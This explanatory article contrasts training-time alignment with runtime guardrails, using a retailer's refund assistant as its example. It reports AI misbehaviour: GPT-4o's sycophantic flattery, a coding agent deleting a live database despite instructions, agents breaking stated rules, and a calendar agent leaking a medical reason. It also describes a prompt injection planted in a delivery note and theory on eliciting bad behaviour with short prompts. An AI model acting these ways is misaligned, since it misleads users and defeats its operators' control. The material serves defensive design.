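# Runtime guardrails and training-time alignment: what each controls, and why companies pay for the checks separately

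## How training and runtime checks control an AI system

Training-time alignment changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so that it tends to behave as its makers intend in every later use. A runtime guardrail, or runtime check, is a component separate from the model's learned behaviour. It inspects an input, output or action while the system runs, then allows, changes or blocks it, or escalates it to a person.

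Commercial systems commonly combine training and runtime checks, but different organisations often provide them. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses the model in its own product or work and usually cannot retrain what it has bought, so it has to build or buy any further checks it wants.

Suppose an online retailer of kitchen goods buys access to a language model and builds an assistant on it that answers customers and issues refunds. This arrangement is ordinary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses a customer-service chatbot for an online shop as its example of an outside product. The retailer's assistant is an agent because it takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. One tool looks up an order and another issues a refund. The retailer also has a policy, the written rules on what the system may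 and may not say or do. To qualify for a refund, goods must have arrived damaged or come back within 30 days. The refund may not exceed what the customer paid, and a member of staff must approve anything above €200.

### One refund, from message to payment

A customer writes that her €240 stand mixer arrived with a cracked bowl, and asks for her money back.

The developer influences what happens next only through the model's weights, which it set months earlier. Training gave the model its habits, such as answering politely, asking for a missing order number and declining to help with fraud. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a long document describing the conduct the company wants is central to this training. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that the document is used in training and so influences behaviour, but acknowledge that the behaviour may still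 fall short of it. The retailer influenced its model's habits only by choosing the model.

The next control is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the retailer's software places before each conversation. The retailer has written its refund rules there in ordinary sentences. OpenAI's models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source, and OpenAI trains them to give priority to its own instructions, then the deployer's, then the user's. If a customer types that she is the shop's manager, her message is still labelled as the user's. Whether the model then treats her as a customer depends on training, since nothing in the prompt enforces the ranking. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the general point that prompting a model to behave in a certain way does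 not guarantee that it will.

Her message then goes through the input check. In this shop, the check is a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely content is to break a policy. The check intervenes when the score passes a set level, called the threshold. A complaint about a cracked bowl scores low and goes through. A jailbreak, which is a user's attempt to make the model produce something it was trained to refuse, ought to score high. An example is a request for weapon instructions wrapped in a short story. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers, describes two ways to time such a check. It can finish before the main model starts, which makes the customer wait briefly, or it can run alongside the model, which avoids the wait but lets the model begin work on a message that may turn out to be unacceptable. Finishing the check first is probably better for an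 assistant that can pay out money.

The model cannot open the retailer's database itself, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, a request to carry out a specific action. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This loop repeats until the model marks its turn as finished, and each pass can bring in text that neither the retailer nor the customer wrote. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. For example, if the order record has a free-text delivery note, someone could use it to tell the assistant to refund the last ten orders as well. OpenAI trains its models to give instructions in tool results no authority by default, but this too is a learned tendency. The retailer's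 input check doesn't catch the injected instruction because it ran earlier, on different text.

The delivery note turns out to be harmless, and the model writes a second tool call to refund €240 on this order. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only text until a program acts on it. The gate is the check that decides on a tool call before it takes effect. The gate in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) compares each proposed call with what the user asked for. If it detects a possible mismatch, it can block the call and ask the user to confirm or clarify. The retailer's gate is cruder, with a few lines of code that look up the price and the delivery date and compare the amount with the policy's limits. The refund does not exceed the €240 the customer paid, but it is above €200, so the gate escalates it.

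A human reviewer now has to decide whether to approve the refund, even if the model has concluded that it is due. OpenAI's guide illustrates the same pause with a support agent that has a tool for cancelling orders. The software records a pending approval instead of executing the call, saves the state of the run, and resumes from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call. In the refund case, a member of staff looks at the customer's photograph of the bowl and approves. The refund tool then runs and transfers €240 from the retailer's account.

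The model writes its confirmation to the customer only after the refund has gone through, and the output check inspects that reply before she sees it. The check might catch another customer's address or the promise of a voucher that the shop does not offer, but it is too late to stop a wrong refund. OpenAI therefore advises programmers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. In OpenAI's toolkit, when several agents pass work along, input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the one that gives the final answer. A retailer that split its assistant into a front desk agent and a refunds agent could have both checks in place and still have nothing inspecting what one agent passes to the other.

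### Probabilities and verdicts

Given a conversation *x*, a language model assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to each possible continuation *y*. The model's weights determine these probabilities. Training changes the weights, so it can shift the probabilities for every conversation at once, including conversations the developer never considered, which no list of rules can do. But nobody can inspect all the results. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the assurance that training gives as statistical, because the training examples are a sparse sample from a practically unlimited range of conversations. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its own models meet cases in real use that no training process covers, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to mistakes elsewhere.

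A runtime check evaluates one event, such as a proposed refund in a particular conversation, and returns a verdict. The verdict doesn't change the model's output distribution, *p*(*y* | *x*), so a model that proposed a bad refund today is just as likely to propose one in the same circumstances tomorrow, and the check will have to catch it again.

The system prompt is part of *x*, so it shifts the probabilities only in conversations that include it. It is neither training nor a runtime check, because it doesn't change the weights or inspect anything.

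Suppose the retailer handles 40,000 refund requests a month and the model proposes an improper refund in one of every 2,000, or 20 in total. The gate's miss rate is the share of real violations it lets through. At 5%, the retailer pays one of the 20 improper refunds. The gate's false-block rate is the share of acceptable content or actions it wrongly stops. At 1%, it holds up about 400 legitimate refunds. Better training would reduce the number of improper proposals, while a better gate would reduce improper payments or wrongly blocked refunds without changing what the model proposes.

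The rate of one in 2,000 is also only an average over the customers who happen to write in. A person who wants a free mixer will search for wordings that make an improper refund far more likely, and may share them.

A runtime check evaluates an actual event, but its verdict can be wrong, and deployers can rely on some checks more than others. A gate that compares an amount with the price on file is right whenever that price is right. A classifier is a trained model, so it misses some violations and blocks some honest customers. Lowering its threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more honest customers. Ramnauth and colleagues add that a classifier can cover only the categories and labelled examples used to build it.

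### Who can change each control, and what record it leaves

Each means of control in the refund's path is a separate layer, and the layers differ in who holds them.

| Layer | Acts on | Who can change it | When a change takes hold | Record of the €240 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every conversation, at every deployer | The developer | With the next trained version | None beyond the transcript |
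| System prompt | Every conversation with this assistant | The retailer | From the next conversation | The wording in force that day |
| Input check | One customer message | The retailer | Once new settings are live | Score and verdict |
| Gate | One tool call | The retailer | Once new settings or code are live | Proposed call, rule and verdict |
| Human reviewer | One escalated call | The retailer | Once staff know the new rule | Who approved it, and when |
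| Output check | One reply | The retailer | Once new settings are live | Score and verdict |

If the retailer notices on a Friday evening that customers are collecting the same refund twice, once through the assistant and once by telephone, it can have the gate check the telephone team's records that same night. Having the developer retrain the model would take longer and still wouldn't fix the problem, because training can't give the model a record of who phones the shop. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a design for checks around small language models, deliberately puts the rules and thresholds in settings that the deployer controls. The deployer can then revise them without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the checks. Changes to training are slower even for a company that owns the model. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to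 about three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind the text.

The model's developer, not just the retailer, holds some of the runtime controls. A developer can run its own monitoring and enforcement around the model. OpenAI may also insert system messages that take priority over the deployer's instructions, and the deployer may never see them.

A developer publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. The retailer can learn from it how the model behaved across many test cases, but not why one customer got a €240 refund. The transcript helps a little because it contains the messages and tool calls, though on some OpenAI models the deployer may not receive the reasoning that the model wrote before it answered. A runtime check can produce a more exact record if someone has set it up to do so. Zhou and colleagues' system records the stage, policy,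 evidence and outcome for each safety decision, including decisions to let something pass. After a bad refund, the decisions to let it pass matter most, because every check it went through made one.

The names for the parties vary enough to cause misunderstanding. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, which would include the retailer. Askell and Carlsmith call the same customer an "operator". Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "developer" for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, and call those who build on other people's models "downstream" developers. The EU's AI Act has its own legal categories. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, while a provider develops a system, or has one developed,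 and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own assistant on a bought model could well be both.

### Two meanings of "guardrail"

The word "guardrail" causes more confusion than any of these terms. Many programmers use it for runtime controls only. Real Python's glossary entry *guardrails* defines them as controls "applied around a model rather than baked into it", and OpenAI's guide for programmers uses the word for automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tools. But OpenAI also described an update to its Model Spec as including "guardrails to prevent harm", in an announcement quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. The Model Spec sets out conduct that OpenAI trains into its models, so these guardrails are learned behaviour. Ramnauth and colleagues use the word for both, with training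 as one kind of guardrail among several.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) instead separates "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is inclined to do, from "external" ones, which limit what an agent can do whatever the model's inclinations. It counts classifiers on inputs and outputs as intrinsic, alongside training. That grouping makes some sense, because a learned classifier gives no guarantee, whereas a hard limit in the refund tool holds however persuasive the customer is. But it is the wrong grouping for dividing up work and money, because it puts classifiers, which the retailer can install by itself, in the same class as training, which only the developer can alter.

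From here on, "guardrail" means only a runtime check. A refusal that a model has learned counts as training, however firm it is. Anthropic's "hard constraints", the short list of things Claude should never do under any instructions, therefore count as training, although Askell and Carlsmith liken them to filters on the model's possible actions. A deployer who is unsure whether a supplier is offering a guardrail or trained behaviour can ask what would remain after a switch to another developer's model. The retailer's gate would still stop a €240 refund and wait for a member of staff, but the old model's refusals would be gone, and the retailer would have to find out what the new one refuses.

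## Decide what to leave to the model's training

The retailer leaves whatever it does not check at runtime to the model's training, and that is most of what the assistant does. The retailer can write checks for refunds and leaked addresses, but nobody can write one for every way a conversation about saucepans might go wrong. How far the retailer can rely on training depends on how developers use it to shape a model's behavior.

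### Learning from human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pre-training. The text includes examples of both patient and rude shop assistants, so the model can imitate either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

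Developers usually begin the correction with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, links rewards to choices:

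*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose one reply to the customer with the cracked mixer bowl apologises and asks for a photograph, and another tells her to read the returns page. If the first reply's reward is 2 higher, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), so people should prefer that reply about 88% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

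In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

where *p* is the model in training and *p*₀ is the same model at the start of this stage. The KL term measures drift. It is the average, over replies that the new model writes, of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y* | *x*), and τ sets how heavily drift counts against reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a simple reason for the penalty, which is that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. Rafailov and colleagues give a more worrying one. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so a model free to chase high scores could drift into replies that the reward model overrates.

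This objective has an exact solution:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / τ)

Ideal training therefore multiplies each reply's starting probability by a positive factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. If τ is 0.5 and one reply's reward is 2 lower than another's, training makes it about 55 times less likely relative to the other. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such training "support-preserving" because every reply that was possible before remains possible, even if it becomes much rarer.

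*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the method's two steps, fitting a reward and then optimising against it, to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes using this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues later removed the need for a separate reward model by rearranging the exact solution to the optimisation step so that the language model learns directly from preference pairs.

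Human preference is still one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The company has to choose how much weight to give each signal, and it acknowledges that the right set is difficult to define.

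### Training from written rules

Human labels run to tens of thousands, too many for anyone to read and work out what values they add up to. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the labels about harm with roughly ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In their example, the model was asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi and named an app. The researchers then had the model criticise and rewrite its own reply. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

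After several rounds, each with a randomly drawn principle, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final rewrites. That model then wrote pairs of replies, and an AI model chose the reply in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human choices about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to them and ran reinforcement learning as before. (Constitutional Classifiers, despite the name, are runtime checks.)

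OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method teaches them the text of the safety rules as well as the verdicts those rules lead to. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant rules in the system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answers, which refer to those rules. Next it deletes the rules from the prompts in these examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model has to learn to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

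OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asked for untraceable payment methods in ROT13, a simple code that shifts each letter by 13 places. Its o1 model decoded the message in its reasoning, compared the request with the policy and refused. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Other researchers have since used strong reasoning models to write such training examples for weaker ones. One such paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model. That would fit the formula above, in which training reweights existing behaviours without deleting them.

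In 2024 OpenAI contrasted its method with Constitutional AI, where the principles were used only to produce labels and the trained model never learned their text. That difference has since narrowed. In the post announcing its 2026 constitution, Anthropic explains that Claude models now use the document to write training data for later models. This data includes material that helps a model learn the document itself, as well as sample conversations, replies and rankings of replies. The constitution has also changed from a list of separate principles to a long explanation of what Anthropic wants and why.

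### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model that follows instructions well will also follow a customer's instruction to ignore the shop's rules, unless training teaches it whose instructions take priority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) provides a training set for teaching models OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which runs from OpenAI's own down to text that a tool returns.

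Stated exactly, the rule narrows the set of all possible replies by going through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. At each rank, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy those instructions. If no replies would be left, it ignores those instructions and moves on. Suppose the retailer's system prompt limits refunds to 30 days and a customer asks for an answer in French. French replies that respect the limit exist, so the model should write one. If she asks for a refund on a toaster she bought last year, no reply can both grant it and respect the limit, so the model should ignore her request.

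Teaching a model the rule is hard because the model can score well on keeping secrets by refusing everything, and an AI judge can misread a subtle conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore used very simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, which a short program can mark. During training, an attacker model writes the conflicting message, tries it on the current model and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. Other tasks use requests that only look forbidden. In one, the model receives a password and is told that it is not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counts as a failure.

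After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of instruction ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

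The retailer is mainly concerned about customers' instructions that conflict with its own. On one test of such conflicts, the score rose from 83% to 95%. The test cases are not a sample of a shop's ordinary traffic, so the remaining 5% doesn't predict how often the model would fail there, but it is too high for a rule about money.

Results also depend on which conflicts the training examples include. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, split tasks into goals and constraints, and found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. Such a conflict might arise when a system prompt tells the model to answer questions about orders and a user asks it to do a different job. Adding examples of such conflicts improved two open models on real-world tasks that their training had not included.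 The only practical way for a deployer to discover a gap like this is to try many kinds of conflict on the finished model.

### What only training supplies

A customer asks a retailer's assistant whether she can keep using a dented pressure cooker until the replacement arrives. The retailer's policy covers refunds but not this question. She needs a clear "no" and a short reason, which the assistant will give only if it learned reasonable judgement in training. A runtime check might block a dangerous answer if someone had foreseen the question, but it wouldn't give her a good one.

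Askell and Carlsmith weigh rules against judgement in similar terms. Rules are predictable, their violations are easy to spot, and people find it harder to talk a model out of them. But rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore prefers judgement for most purposes and keeps firm rules for cases where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. The retailer can divide its policy the same way. The €200 limit is a rule, so it belongs in the gate. Answering a worried owner of a dented pressure cooker takes judgement, which only the model can exercise.

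Training a model to follow a narrow rule can also have unexpected effects. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They warn that if Claude learned to do this even when it didn't help the person, it could generalise to caring more about covering itself than about helping.

Honesty depends on training for a different reason. A check can compare a quoted price with the price list, but it has nothing to compare against if a customer asks whether the €90 pan is worth twice as much as the €45 one and the assistant recommends the more expensive pan without a good reason.

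The quality of a refusal also comes from training. Bai and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation, because the people rating it had rewarded evasion. The researchers trained its successor to engage with the request and explain its objection. For the retailer, a filter can replace a bad reply with a fixed apology, while a well-trained model can tell a customer on day 34 that she is too late for a refund and suggest the manufacturer's warranty.

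Training also works where runtime checks are missing or weak. The retailer's staff may use the same model to summarise suppliers' emails without a gate or classifier. Customers may write in a language that the input classifier handles badly, a weakness of such filters that Ramnauth and colleagues mention. In both cases the retailer has only the model's trained behaviour to rely on, which is a good reason to test that behaviour before choosing a model.

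### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to the reward signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the programmer Willison, quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Fortune (2025) also reported a hacker's claim that the wording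 of ChatGPT's hidden system prompt could have contributed.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune that the company's Model Spec already had a whole section against sycophancy. The rule did not help once the reward signals favoured something else.

A filter that inspects one message at a time would have found little to flag. A reply that warmly praises someone's plan to leave her job and sell cakes breaks no policy, and it may even be right. The fault was that the model praised too many plans, which can't be detected from a single reply. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally, in conversations where each reply looks acceptable but the series does harm.

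Some replies were harmful on their own. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A self-harm classifier could well have stopped that reply, but ChatGPT would have kept flattering users in its other replies.

OpenAI's tests before release also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

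So the prompt helped as a stopgap, but the full fix was a different set of weights. A retailer in that position could have edited its own prompt, but it could have gone back to the earlier weights only if its supplier still offered them.

### Where training falls short

Training can make a fault rare but can't guarantee that it never happens, so whether it is rare enough depends on how often the model runs. If 1 in 100,000 replies contains the fault, a service that sends a million replies a day produces it about ten times a day. The retailer, sending one reply for each of its 40,000 monthly refund requests, would see it about once every two and a half months. It could accept that rate for a cold tone, but not for a leaked customer address.

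Training also cannot supply facts that did not exist when it ended. The price of a mixer may have changed this morning, and the employee who approves large refunds may have gone on leave. Askell and Carlsmith list limited knowledge of the context of use as one of the main causes of unsafe behaviour. The retailer can put today's prices into the conversation, but the model may still fail to use them.

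Further training can weaken what earlier training achieved. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI damaged a good behavior while trying to improve others. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which already behaved well on the traits they were studying, on statements that showed the opposite traits until it displayed them. Their result shows that anyone able to fine-tune a model can deliberately reverse its behavior, but it does not measure how much good behavior a model would lose if a well-meaning retailer fine-tuned it on the retailer's own chat logs. A retailer that does so should assume that the developer's published test results no longer describe its model, and repeat the tests that matter to it.

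Most deployers can't change a model's weights, and even developers often use a faster fix. In its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it handled some child-safety issues largely by changing the system prompt of its app, claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for future releases. A retailer that uses the model through its own software writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't get that fix automatically.

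Developers don't rely on training alone for the most serious risks either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. The general-use form has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

### Whether users can draw out any behaviour that remains

All these rates are based on the assumption that prompts arrive more or less by chance, but an attacker chooses the prompt. Wolf and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, if a model still gives a bad behaviour any probability at all, some prompt will draw it out.

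They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component *P*₋ and a well-behaved one *P*₊:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence of a prompt shifts weight towards the component more likely to have produced it. A sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly exp(β), where β measures how different the two components are.

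Suppose α is one in 100 million and β is 10, which is within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama models. One such sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000, but they are still only about 1 in 4,500. A second sentence raises them to nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the bad component.

Their theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's expected behaviour to within a margin ε of the level set for the bad component. The number of sentences needed is at most about

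(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Because α enters only through its logarithm, making the behaviour 10,000 times rarer adds less than one sentence to the prompt needed to elicit it when β is 10. In the researchers' experiments, about three sentences were enough to make Llama 2's chat model misbehave.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but the theorem also assumes that the bad one stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Nothing guarantees that a real model contains such a component. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture is one modelling choice among others.

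The proof also faces a practical objection, because it draws its prompt from the bad component, which no attacker can reach. In the experiments, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for that component. Someone attacking a closed model has to find a prompt another way, and Guo and colleagues' results against human testers suggest that training can make this harder. For a deployer, how hard a prompt is to find matters more than the fact that one exists.

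Under the theory, deployers can also lengthen the attack that the theorem guarantees by adding a system prompt that encourages good behaviour. The added length is proportional to the length of the system prompt, although in the experiment the prompt delayed the failure by only about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies lengthen the attack in the same way. A cap on message length might also help.

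Some output filters face a similar limit. Wolf and colleagues show that if a system generates *n* replies and keeps the best one, an attack needs only log(*n*)/β more sentences. With 1,000 replies and β at 10, that is 0.7 of a sentence. Dutt and colleagues tested several kinds of filter on current models and found that more filtering reduced the rate of harmful output until it levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harm largely by keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harmful text.

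Choosing the best of the model's replies also differs from using a gate like the retailer's, which can reject every refund the model proposes. The retailer can reasonably leave tone, honesty and most judgement to training, because an occasional lapse there is tolerable and no check could do the job. Where a customer would profit from a lapse, the retailer should expect someone to eventually find wording that causes one, and should have the decision made by a check that the customer's wording can't affect.

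## Sort the possible failures by what can stop them

Before the retailer builds or buys any checks, it should list what could go wrong and identify which control could stop each failure. For example, a check that a customer's wording can't affect is the right control for a refund limit, but it would be useless against flattery.

### Turn losses into rules

Safety engineers already use a method for making such a list for aircraft and self-driving cars. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents. The retailer first lists the people its assistant affects, including those who never talk to it, and what each of them values. The retailer then turns each value into a possible loss, asks what the assistant could do to cause that loss, and decides which losses matter enough to act on.

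Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacked the assistant, and its tools for reading a calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone. The leak came from using one after the other, so reviewing each tool separately would probably have missed it.

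The retailer's list might include a shopper learning another customer's address, or someone collecting refunds all day. It should also cover a buyer's friend who receives a mixer as a gift and never contacts the shop, because the order record contains the friend's address.

Each loss then needs a rule that someone could apply to a record of events and get a definite answer. Designers of agents often skip this step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard tests) of agents' security and safety. In 61% of them the agent received no rules at all, and in another 24% it received only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without a definition of the key word. "Don't give unreasonable refunds" has the same fault, which a designer could fix by writing "Refunds to one customer may not exceed €500 in a calendar day" instead.

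Once the rules are written, the retailer asks what information someone would need to detect a breach, and whether they could detect it before the harm is done. That information can be a number in the shop's records, the meaning of a sentence, or a pattern across hundreds of conversations.

### Choose a control for each rule

The firmest control is a permission, which determines what tools and data the assistant can reach. An assistant with no tool for changing bank details can't change them, whatever anyone types. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary access control ignores what happened earlier, so it can't express a limit on a day's total. To enforce such a limit, the retailer needs a fixed rule, a few lines of code that compare facts and give the same answer every time.

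A classifier can detect breaches that require interpreting text, though it makes some errors. A person makes fewer errors but can review only a small number of cases. The system prompt suits information the model needs for its answers, and instructions the retailer can tolerate the model occasionally breaking. Training has to cover the rest. The prompt always seems to work, so it would be a mistake to start at that end of the list and stop at the first control that looks adequate.

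Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can write a precise rule into a prompt in a minute, and the model will usually follow it. But in one incident Baracaldo describes, a coding agent deleted a live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule on the database would have stopped the agent.

Hong and colleagues measured how often prompts fail in this way. They put the full rules in the system prompt and counted the tasks in which an agent broke at least one rule that a fixed check could have enforced. In airline customer service, GPT-4o broke such a rule in 52% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. Across all their tests, the share ranged from 20% to 78% and was highest when simulated users tried to provoke a breach. Newer models probably break fewer rules, but the retailer would still pay for each remaining breach.

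Adding the fixed checks removed all these breaches, but that was guaranteed because the researchers counted only breaches that the checks block. The agents also completed slightly more tasks in every test, although some of the gains could be chance. A blocked agent received an explanation and could then try a permitted action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that small checks on tool calls and database records improved both safety and task success.

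Here is the result for five rules that the retailer might write.

| Rule | Information needed to detect a breach | When a breach shows | Assign it to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to one customer stay within €500 a day | Customer, date, amount and the day's total so far | At the tool call, before payment | Fixed rule in the gate | Arithmetic on the shop's records settles it |
| The assistant discloses no other customer's personal data | Whose data the reply contains | In the draft reply | Permission, then a classifier | The model can't pass on records it never received, but what remains needs interpretation |
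| The assistant states the refund policy correctly | The policy and the meaning of the reply | In the draft reply | System prompt and fixed wording, then a classifier | The model needs the policy to answer, and software can insert the standard text, but paraphrases need interpretation |
| The assistant does not mislead customers to please them | What it tells customers who hope for different answers | Often only across many conversations | Training, with people reviewing samples | Each reply may look acceptable by itself |
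| A confirmation eventually follows every refund | Everything that happens afterwards | At no definite moment | Fixed rule in the refund software, and a person for failures | A gate can stop a payment but can't make a message go out |

### What a gate can enforce perfectly

Suppose a customer asks for refunds of €180, €190 and €150 on the same day. Each is below the €200 limit, so no member of staff sees any of them. The gate keeps a total for each customer and each day, and allows a refund of *v* euros only if

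total so far + *v* ≤ 500

After two refunds the total is €370. The third would raise it to €520, so the gate blocks it before any money moves.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves exactly which rules a gate can enforce this well. Ray treats a rule as a set *P* of acceptable sequences of actions, which may go on forever. The rule is a "safety property", in a technical sense of the phrase, if every unacceptable sequence reaches a point at which the breach is final. In symbols, for every sequence *x* outside *P* there is a number *n* such that

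*x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ followed by *y* is outside *P*, for every continuation *y*

The refund that raises the day's total to €520 is such a point, because nothing the assistant does later can put it right.

Ray's gate receives the actions already taken, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. To count as enforcing the rule, the gate has to be both sound, meaning it never lets a breach through whatever the model proposes, and transparent, meaning it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence that complies. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks every refund is sound and a gate that allows every refund is transparent.

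According to the theorem, a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise, from what it remembers and the answers it gets, whether the sequence so far is still acceptable. (The rule must also permit at least one sequence.)

Half of the proof works like the cap. The gate tracks the sequence and blocks any action that would make a breach final. The other half concerns a rule that forbids some sequence that never reaches a point of no return. Every opening part of that sequence also begins a sequence that complies. The gate can't distinguish the two, so to be transparent it must allow the next action. The same is true at every later step, so the whole forbidden sequence goes through.

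The idea is older than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. One example is a rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file, which requires the monitor to remember only whether the program has read one. Schneider also noted that such monitors can't enforce some safety properties. Ray's theorem gives the exact boundary of what gates can enforce on agents, whose actions carry data such as names and amounts and often can't be reversed.

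Even a perfect gate depends on the facts it receives. Ray's version of the daily cap needs a trusted clock for the date. The retailer's gate also needs a way to identify each customer, because someone with two accounts gets two caps.

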